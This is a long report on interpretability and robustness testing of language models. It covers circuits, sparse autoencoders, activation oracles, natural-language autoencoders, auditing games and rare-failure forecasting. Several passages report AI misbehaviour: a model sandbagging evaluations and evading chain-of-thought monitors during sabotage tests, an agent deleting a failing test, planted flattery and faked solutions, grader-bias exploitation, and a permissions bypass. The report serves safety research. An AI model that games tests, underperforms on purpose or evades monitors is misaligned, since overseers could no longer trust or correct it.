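Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early and fairly small language model. In one, the model is given a text in which Matthew and Robert were at school and Robert gave someone a ring, and it should name Matthew. In the other, it is given a text about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and it should give the colour of the pencil. The researchers used path patching to find which attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) mattered most for each task.

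In the task with names, some heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. Others use this to send a signal that suppresses "Robert". A last group, the mover heads, copies the remaining name into the answer. In the task with colours, heads again detect a repeated word, this time "pencil". Another set of heads then gathers what the question is about and sends a signal that determines which colour the mover heads copy, instead of suppressing the repeated word.

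Of the 32 heads that ranked in the top 2% by importance for either task, 25 (78%) did so for both. That figure depends on the researchers' choice of cutoff, and they note that nobody has an exact way to measure overlap. They also found essentially no overlap between the circuit for names and a published circuit for deciding which of two numbers is greater. So the model seems to reuse mechanisms for some tasks and not for others, and an analyst has to find out which case applies.

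Although the two tasks share heads, the model was less reliable on the second. In every example of the first task, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. In the second, it gave the right colour in only 49.6% of examples, where picking one of the three colours at random would score 33%. The heads that send the suppressing signal were active in the second task too, but they spread the signal over all the colours, which did not help the model pick the right one. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they did with names, accuracy on the second task rose to 93.7%.

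This experiment is the best evidence here that understanding a circuit can improve a model's performance on another task. It also shows that test results may not transfer between tasks with similar circuits. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for the two tasks overlapped by 78%, yet performance differed by 50 percentage points. The operator of the public chat wanted to know whether the model handles dose questions in Hungarian as it does in English. A 78% overlap between the circuits for the two languages would not be enough reason to count English tests towards the Hungarian limit. The overlap would be more useful for deciding what to test. If the circuits differed in a handful of heads, the operator could look up what those heads do and write Hungarian questions that depend on them.

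### Labels that fail on new text

An explanation can fit all the examples a researcher looked at and still fail on new ones. Researchers call this an interpretability illusion. It arises easily with features, because people usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

A 2026 overview of the field by Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature researchers found that seemed to stand for God. On closer inspection, features like this could respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to their label. Different teams mapping the same model also reported different features.

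The choice of texts matters more for a general-purpose system than for one with a single task. A feature labelled "dose for a child" on the basis of hospital letters might also respond to doses for cats and dogs in the public chat, because the labeller had not seen such questions and the SAE had not been trained on them. Testing the label means checking whether it predicts when the feature is active on texts from every group of uses, including texts where it should be inactive. The descriptions that Arora and colleagues relied on were selected using a version of this test. For each neuron, a language model proposed 20 descriptions, and another model predicted the neuron's activations from each. The researchers who produced the descriptions kept the one that gave the best predictions. Even the best of 20 can be poor, and a description that predicts well on the texts used to score it may not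 do so on other kinds of text.

A simplified copy of the model raises the same concern. An SAE or transcoder never reproduces the original activations perfectly, and the part it misses has no label. In the standard evaluation, researchers may include this unexplained remainder in the circuit as if it were a feature. Training also minimises the average error, so an SAE can reconstruct common text well but do badly on a rare language or an unusual kind of document, where an operator most needs help.

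Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Championing Foundation Models*, repeat an argument that an explanation which matched a model's computations perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must leave something out. They expect explanations to miss the real cause when an attacker has crafted the input to produce a wrong answer. The argument doesn't show that the omitted part is important in any given case, but an attacker has a reason to search for cases in which it is.

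A good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features are meaningful either. Claflin argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that SAEs reconstruct activations accurately but consistently leave features with several meanings. The usual summary scores for SAEs also often cannot distinguish features that the network learned from artefacts of the method. A sensible control is to train another SAE on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and check whether it scores lower.

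### SAE features against probes

Probes, the simpler method, have mostly worked better than SAEs for detecting a known property. Citing two comparisons from 2025, Arora and colleagues write that supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples as probes do, often outperform SAEs and similar techniques. One of the two is AxBench, which tests methods for finding concepts in language models and using them to steer the models' behaviour. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, reports that SAEs did worse on AxBench than even simple baselines, and mentions a broader criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple analysis of the data. Astral Codex Ten reports the same pattern for practical uses such as lie detection.

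This should be expected, because labels specify the property a probe should find, and training devotes all of the probe's weights to it. An SAE receives no labels and has to divide its features among everything in the text. If it splits "request for a cyberattack" into thirty narrow features, or leaves it partly in the reconstruction error, no single feature will match the probe. An operator could combine the thirty features, but choosing their weights would require labelled examples and amount to training another probe.

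SAEs can still be useful when nobody has labels. Someone investigating why the letter tool fails on scanned notes could compare the features active in failures and in successes, and find a difference that no one had thought to look for. They could then collect examples of it and train a probe to monitor it. The 2025 comparisons do not test this exploratory use, so they are not evidence against it. They also don't show that it works better than the obvious alternative, reading a sample of the failures.

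Researchers still use the method. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts tools for exploring models' features, lists SAEs for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

### How much of a model the analysis covers

The SAEs in the subject–verb study had eight times as many features as the activations they rewrote. At 4,096 activations per token, that is 32,768 features at one place in the model, or more than a million across 32 layers. At one minute per label, a person would need about ten years of full-time work to label them all once. Language models can write the labels instead, but someone has to check a sample of those labels in every context that matters.

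Circuits are smaller than full lists of features, but Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a human to interpret easily. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and only 257 of them appeared in the Dallas circuit. The researchers described 23 of those 257, fewer than one in ten. They also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand.

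The connections are even more numerous. For subject–verb agreement, the researchers started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections in each example. They had to keep about 100,000 of these to preserve more than 80% of the behaviour. The task was to choose between two forms of a verb, so the circuit for an open-ended task such as drafting a discharge letter could well be far larger.

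Using neurons instead of learned features saves compute and memory because there is no SAE to train or load. The attribution method in this study needs one backward pass through the model for each calculation, while the standard alternative used ten. An operator who only needs to know which neurons affect one decision can get a list with fairly little compute, but most of the effort goes into interpreting the list and testing whether it holds for other inputs. A claim based on such an analysis should therefore state its coverage, which is the share of behaviours, inputs or computations it examined.

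### Using a partial understanding

Some improvements don't require high coverage. A method called SHIFT relies on a rough guess about which features merely correlate with the right answer. Researchers remove those features and use the rest of the model as the classifier.

The simplified bird classifier described earlier shows what this could achieve. If researchers removed the background from the calculation completely, so that $\tau = 0$, accuracy would be

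$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\operatorname{erf}\left(\sqrt{\frac{m_1}{2}}\right)\right),$$

which is 84% on any background with the values used there. Accuracy on a balanced test would rise from 61% to 84%, but accuracy on data like the training set would fall from about 95% to 84%. An operator who looked only at the average over familiar pictures would conclude that the repair had made the classifier worse.

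In a real network, the removal will probably be incomplete or damage something useful. For example, features for water may also help the classifier recognise wet feathers. But ordinary tests on the unusual pictures can show whether the change helped, so nobody has to rely on the researchers' explanation.

A more ambitious option is to build models that are easier to analyse. In weight-sparse training, developers force most connections in a network to be zero. A neuron that takes input from five others instead of several thousand is much easier to trace. OpenAI has published circuits from small language models trained this way, and Barez and colleagues describe related methods that limit the number of active features or the attention between tokens. Arora and colleagues think mainstream designs may be moving in a similar direction. Many large models now use a mixture of experts, which sends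 each token through only a few of the available MLPs.

Sparse training is mostly up to the model's developer rather than the hospital or the chat service, because an instruction or a filter can't add it to a finished model. Findings from a sparse model don't automatically apply to the dense model in the product, even if both give the same answers, because they may compute them differently. A buyer who wants the benefit would have to choose a model trained this way and accept any loss in performance.

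### Whether neurons were readable all along

The need for SAEs rests largely on the belief that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the field had misread the evidence. He had helped produce that evidence as co-author of a well-known 2020 study of an image model.

His main example is the neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detects a pointed, V-like shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because a clever observer can invent a common theme for almost any two pictures. A theme is much better supported if it correctly predicts which other pictures the neuron does and doesn't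 respond to. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Cammarata proposes that neurons acquire several meanings by a process he calls recursive generalisation. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary that quotes his essay at length, includes his example of a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last meanings would think them unrelated. Another neuron responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. The strings, once decoded, and the Bengali, once translated, also contained "pr" words. Superposition would combine meanings in a neuron because they rarely occur at the same time,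 while recursive generalisation combines them because the network treats them as similar.

In the essay, Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron's activation can move. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3. In 2023, he had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. He now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them.

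*I Can See Everything* warns against treating the move from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement, since the models and methods differ. The two GPT-2 XL results do concern the same model, and sampling error on the later one is only about 4 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the difference between them. A change in what counts as a single meaning could explain part of the difference. Cammarata allows a neuron's main function to have small offshoots and gives less weight to low-level activations, so a stricter judge might count many of the same neurons as mixed.

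IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still look mixed to him. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper with the details is still to come.

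The subject–verb experiments independently support part of his case. If about 200 neurons can do what researchers thought required SAE features, neurons are at least a reasonable place to start. But a small circuit doesn't show that each neuron in it has one meaning, since a neuron that matters for agreement could also be involved in many other tasks.

Cammarata also argues that understanding accumulates because, as in a crossword, each neuron that researchers identify limits what its neighbours can mean. It may therefore be easier to understand a whole network than to extract one vague concept, such as deception, from it. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* takes this possibility seriously but stresses that he may be wrong about the finding or its implications. It also cites a contrary view from Chris Olah of Anthropic, who has said that much of what neural networks contain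 may be effectively unobservable.

If Cammarata is right about single neurons, 2% to 4% of them would remain unexplained, which is 20,000 to 40,000 in a network with a million. Nanda raises another problem with completeness, as Hindustan Times reports: a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. A hundred active neurons form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and labels for individual neurons don't explain what any of these combinations does. To show that the letter tool never substitutes the usual dose for the patient's own, someone would have to understand how the neurons for medicines, numbers and patients work together in every kind of letter the hospital writes.

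## Auditing a model through descriptions in ordinary language

A description in ordinary language can cover anything, including a problem nobody thought to ask about, which suits a general-purpose system whose operator can't list every way it might fail. By contrast, a probe detects only a property that someone has named, and a list of labelled neurons leaves the auditor to work out what they do in combination. To get a description, an auditor can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, train a second model to describe the first one's activations, or calculate which words the activations are likely to lead to. The results are easy to read but much harder to verify.

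### What a chain of thought can show

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. On a long task, this text can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. For example, a coding agent might write that a test keeps failing and that deleting the test would remove the error. An auditor who saw only the finished code would have to notice the missing test.

A model's chain of thought is also an output, and it may leave out something the answer depends on. To test for this, researchers often ask a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and then ask it again without the hint. If the answer changes, the hint influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. For example, if removing the hint changes 200 out of 1,000 answers, and the model had mentioned the hint in 50 of those 200 cases,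 it disclosed the hint's influence only a quarter of the time.

Good results with planted hints may not carry over to other influences. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) cite a method in *Would this change your answer?* that gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. They built a procedure called CHIVE, in which an AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In models that write a chain of thought, CHIVE found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning, and some cases where the reasoning was unfaithful.

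### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

A chain of thought can leave out a lot and still be useful for monitoring, as long as it reveals misbehaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, calls this property monitorability and defines it as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about misbehaviour (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*).

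OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding that Astra's monitorability is significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths.

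OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If the monitor relied on the chain of thought, halving either rate would halve the flags. To tell the two apart, a tester needs to measure the monitor separately on tasks where the misbehaviour is already known.

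OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Future designs may make this more urgent. Astra reportedly uses a looped architecture, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing text. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until no readable reasoning remained.

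### Asking questions about activations

An activation verbaliser is a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. One approach, LatentQA, trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this to questions of any kind.

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The auditor runs that model on a text and saves its activations from one layer. The auditor then writes a question for the oracle, with a placeholder token for each saved activation. At an early layer of the oracle, a saved activation $v$ is combined with the placeholder's own activation $h$:

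$$h' = h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The scaling gives the added part the same length as $h$, so activations from different sources have the same strength. The oracle then writes an answer.

The researchers trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Others were yes/no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the text behind the activations. This task needs no labels, so researchers can create examples from any text.

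The researchers tested the oracles on models with secrets that never appeared in the text. Other researchers had trained 20 of these models to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals. On a task with secret instructions in code, it scored 59% against 52%. These are clear improvements over other interpretability tools, but the oracle missed the secret word too often to settle a question by itself. The oracles also weren't trained to express uncertainty, so they often answered even when they had little evidence.

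An oracle can be right without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. Since much of its training consists of predicting nearby tokens, it may answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations, which researchers call text inversion. If the hospital asked where a dose in a draft letter came from, the oracle might recover the words around the dose and produce a sensible guess, as anyone reading the letter could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes of publicly released oracles to text inversion. Other answers were too vague to prove wrong, and when the testers pressed for specifics, the oracles' answers were confident but invented. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends training on activations from several layers and on text the model itself wrote, but expects the largest gains to come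 from replacing the token-prediction task with a better one.

### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither a question nor labelled answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses activations and then tries to rebuild them, but it uses an English description in place of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a description, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation $\hat{h}$. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

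$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many texts. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then sample descriptions from the verbaliser and reward those that let the reconstructor recover the activation most accurately, while training the reconstructor on the same descriptions. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

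This objective doesn't require a description to be true. A hospital number identifies a patient without describing the illness, and a description might similarly identify an activation without explaining it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states this objection in its title. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses evidence from an early, independently developed version of the method. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

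An auditor can get stronger evidence by editing a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", with similar changes throughout. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked only about half the time and produced some odd lines, but it gives causal evidence that the description captured something the model used.

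An auditor may also receive a fine-tuned copy of the model an NLA was built for, such as the software firm's version trained on old discharge letters. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether verbalisers trained only on the original models could still be used on fine-tuned copies, using twelve models fine-tuned to conceal a word. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead gave the verbaliser the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and recovered the secret word for most of the models tested. The software firm could use the same comparison to look for unintended effects of its fine-tuning, although these would probably be less distinct than a single secret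 word.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of words by calculation, with no second model to invent a story. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July. They measured how a small change to the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the final layer at the same position and later ones. Then they averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

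$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation $h_\ell$, the lens applies this average effect and then the model's usual last step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr).$$

Here norm rescales the result, $W_U$ converts it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens averages across many prompts to find the words an activation tends to lead to, because in a single prompt it may lead to a word for reasons specific to that prompt.

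In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither word appeared in the output. In another, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, the model answered "rugby".

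The main finding is that these words account for little of the model's activations. The researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part contained a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance, yet swapping it moved the new word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers suppressed the lens directions, the model still wrote fluently but performed poorly on more complex reasoning. They conclude that the model has a small shared set of representations that it can both report and reason with. They compare this to the global workspace, a theory of conscious access in the human brain, but take no position on whether the model has experiences.

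The lens can show an auditor reasoning that never reaches the output. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that graded it, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. But a list of words leaves out how they relate. If the lens showed "usual" and "dose" while the letter tool was writing, the hospital still couldn't tell whether the model was using the usual dose or rejecting it. The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, though *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) develops a method for longer ones. For roughly the first third of the layers, the basic lens produces mostly noise. Most of the activations lie outside the lens directions, so the absence of a worrying word is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

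### Audits of models with planted behaviours

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor.

The benchmark contains 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models. They trained two versions on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all four on example answers that conceal the behaviour, and also penalised one model in each pair for confessing.

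The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question the model in an ordinary chat in every condition, and in most it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary questioning | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
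| Writing the user's next message, prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a prescribed opening, prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools have a helper model write many varied prompts, which the agent rarely did by itself, and none of them reads activations. Tools that read or change internals helped with the models that were easiest to audit, those that learned from documents and had no penalty for confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with a penalty for confessing, these tools did worse on average than questioning alone, by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

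Tools that use the model's internals made a large difference in some cases. On an easy version of a model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with questioning alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder added, and 14 with an activation oracle added. But it succeeded in 15 with either of two helper-model tools, so it didn't need access to the internals.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence often did not improve the audit. Agents ignored some tools, followed false leads, or saw the relevant evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. In the model that faked solutions, for example, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The scoring was generous, because a run could count as successful and still leave an operator with nine false suspicions to investigate.

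### Predicting ordinary behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour may leave unusually clear traces in its activations, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used CHIVE to test the same kinds of tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers produced by a short program in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent renamed the program's "max" and "min" parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The original parameter names had apparently caused the error.

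The researchers turned such experiments into questions for another agent, which saw the original conversation and a proposed edit and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times, but none of these tools improved predictions over reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for predicting agents from three developers. An overnight search for better prompts and settings did not change the result.

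The tools sometimes improved the agents' answers, but misleading or incomplete output cancelled out the gains. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but an agent could usually see both in the conversation already. They described a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

This result does not cover steering or activation patching, since the researchers let the tools read activations but not change them. It also concerns fairly simple behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a better result on a model with a planted objective, where agents with an NLA found the root cause more effectively than agents without one. The two results are compatible if planted behaviours are easier to read, but operators mostly need to find faults that nobody planted.

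CHIVE may be more useful to the operator of the public chat than the tools it tested. It too starts without a named property, it needs only black-box access, and a complete investigation costs about $1 to $2. The operator could investigate 1,000 unexpected behaviours for the price of a few days' work by one reviewer. However, CHIVE can only investigate behaviour that appears in the sampled responses and that the screening model flags as odd.

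### What descriptions added to the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written entirely in English. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as something other than English. In five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model started writing in it. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language.

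In this case, the NLA supplied a hypothesis that the researchers could check against the training data. The audit also found signs that the model sometimes recognised an evaluation without saying so, which affects how far testers can trust its behaviour in tests. The researchers could not check this directly because no record of the model's beliefs exists. They could show only that NLA descriptions suggesting this recognition appeared more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after they made the test prompts more realistic.

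In a blog post about their study, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues discuss how to read similar claims in system cards, such as a recent one that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it thought doing so was illegitimate, and a description of its activations does not establish that. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence. They also point out that most such case studies don't report what an auditor could have concluded from the conversation alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool added. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which uses these tools in its own system cards, so they had little incentive to understate the tools' value.

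### Exposing a fluent but wrong description

Suppose the hospital's letter tool puts the usual dose of a medicine into a draft, and an activation verbaliser produces the explanation that the patient's record was unclear. This sounds plausible and a doctor might accept it, but an auditor can test it in several ways.

The easiest check is to compare the description with the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often get the theme right but the details wrong, for example by naming a king the text never mentions. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The auditor can also give another language model the conversation without the activations and ask it for an explanation. If the two explanations match, the verbaliser may have added nothing to what the conversation already shows.

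Next, the auditor can replace the activations with those from an unrelated letter and ask the same question. An oracle that gives the same answer is probably not using the activations. If the question offers two options, the auditor should ask it in both orders, because a verbaliser may favour whichever option comes last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses both orders for this reason.

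Repeating the question helps show how far to trust an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four oracles that named a secret word correctly in 17% to 65% of cases. For free-text answers, the best guide to accuracy was how often 20 sampled answers agreed. But this check misses any error that the oracle makes every time. In *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe*, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found that an oracle built from a model with an unwanted behaviour was unreliable at detecting that behaviour in other models. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to detect particular concepts.

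An auditor can look for the verbaliser's blind spots by testing it on cases with known answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers with nine different native languages, on the assumption that the model can infer a writer's native language but would not normally mention it. The hospital could use drafts for which it already knows where the dose came from. If the verbaliser fails on those, its account of the disputed letter deserves little weight.

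The most direct test is to change the supposed cause. Hospital staff can make the unclear entry unambiguous, then generate 30 new drafts. If the usual dose still appears as often as before, the unclear entry did not cause it.

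## Testing robustness across tasks, attacks and long assignments

Behavioural tests supply most of the evidence for a robustness claim and need only black-box access. Hospital staff run such a test when they edit one entry in a patient's record and generate 30 new drafts. These tests are harder to design for a system with many uses, and harder to score when the system works for hours at a time.

### Sampling every group of uses

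In stratified testing, the tester divides the uses into groups, called strata, and tests each one separately, so that failures in a small group don't go unnoticed. For the public chat, useful divisions are the kind of task, the language, the length of the conversation, and whether the model can use tools such as web search. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of real traffic and fails at a measured rate $\hat{p}_g$, the overall failure rate is

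$$\sum_g w_g\,\hat{p}_g.$$

The weights correct for testing small groups more heavily than their share of traffic. The tester should report both this average and the highest $\hat{p}_g$, and name the group with that highest value.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten openly available models as agents on 396 tasks. The tasks covered three kinds of work at four lengths, measured by the time a person would need, with 33 tasks for each combination. The table gives the average share of each task that the agents completed correctly.

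| | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Editing code | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Processing documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The average score falls moderately as tasks get longer, but the score for editing code halves while the score for documents hardly changes. Code is the best group on the shortest tasks and the worst on the longest, so a company that tested its coding agent on short tasks would misjudge where it is weak. One reason for the difference is that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how many actions an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while a coding task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

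The number of groups to test grows quickly as conditions are combined. Five kinds of task, 12 languages, three lengths, and tools on or off make 360 groups. Running 150 tests per group gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in a group that fails 2% of the time, but requires 54,000 tests in total.

The worst of 360 results will also partly reflect bad luck. If the true failure rate were 2% in every combination, there would still be a 71% chance that at least one combination would show nine or more failures in 150 tests, an apparent rate of 6% or higher. The tester should rerun the worst groups on fresh cases before reporting a figure for them. Comparisons between models need similar care, since *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that agents' rankings vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty levels and the judge.

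### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure that happens once in a million uses has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 54,000 tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from smaller samples. Because a model can answer the same query differently each time, the method uses a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a safe answer 100 times in a row may still get a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts.

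The tester first estimates the elicitation probability $p$ of every test query and converts it into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which spreads out the very small probabilities. Next, the tester takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to them. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, the line is

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

Extending the line to $S = 1/n$ gives a forecast for the most dangerous of $n$ queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, in which the tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. The researchers assume the Gumbel shape.

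Suppose the elicitation probability is $10^{-6}$ for the most dangerous query in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for the most dangerous in 1,000. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The probability would then be about 0.2% for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the most dangerous in 100,000. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures.

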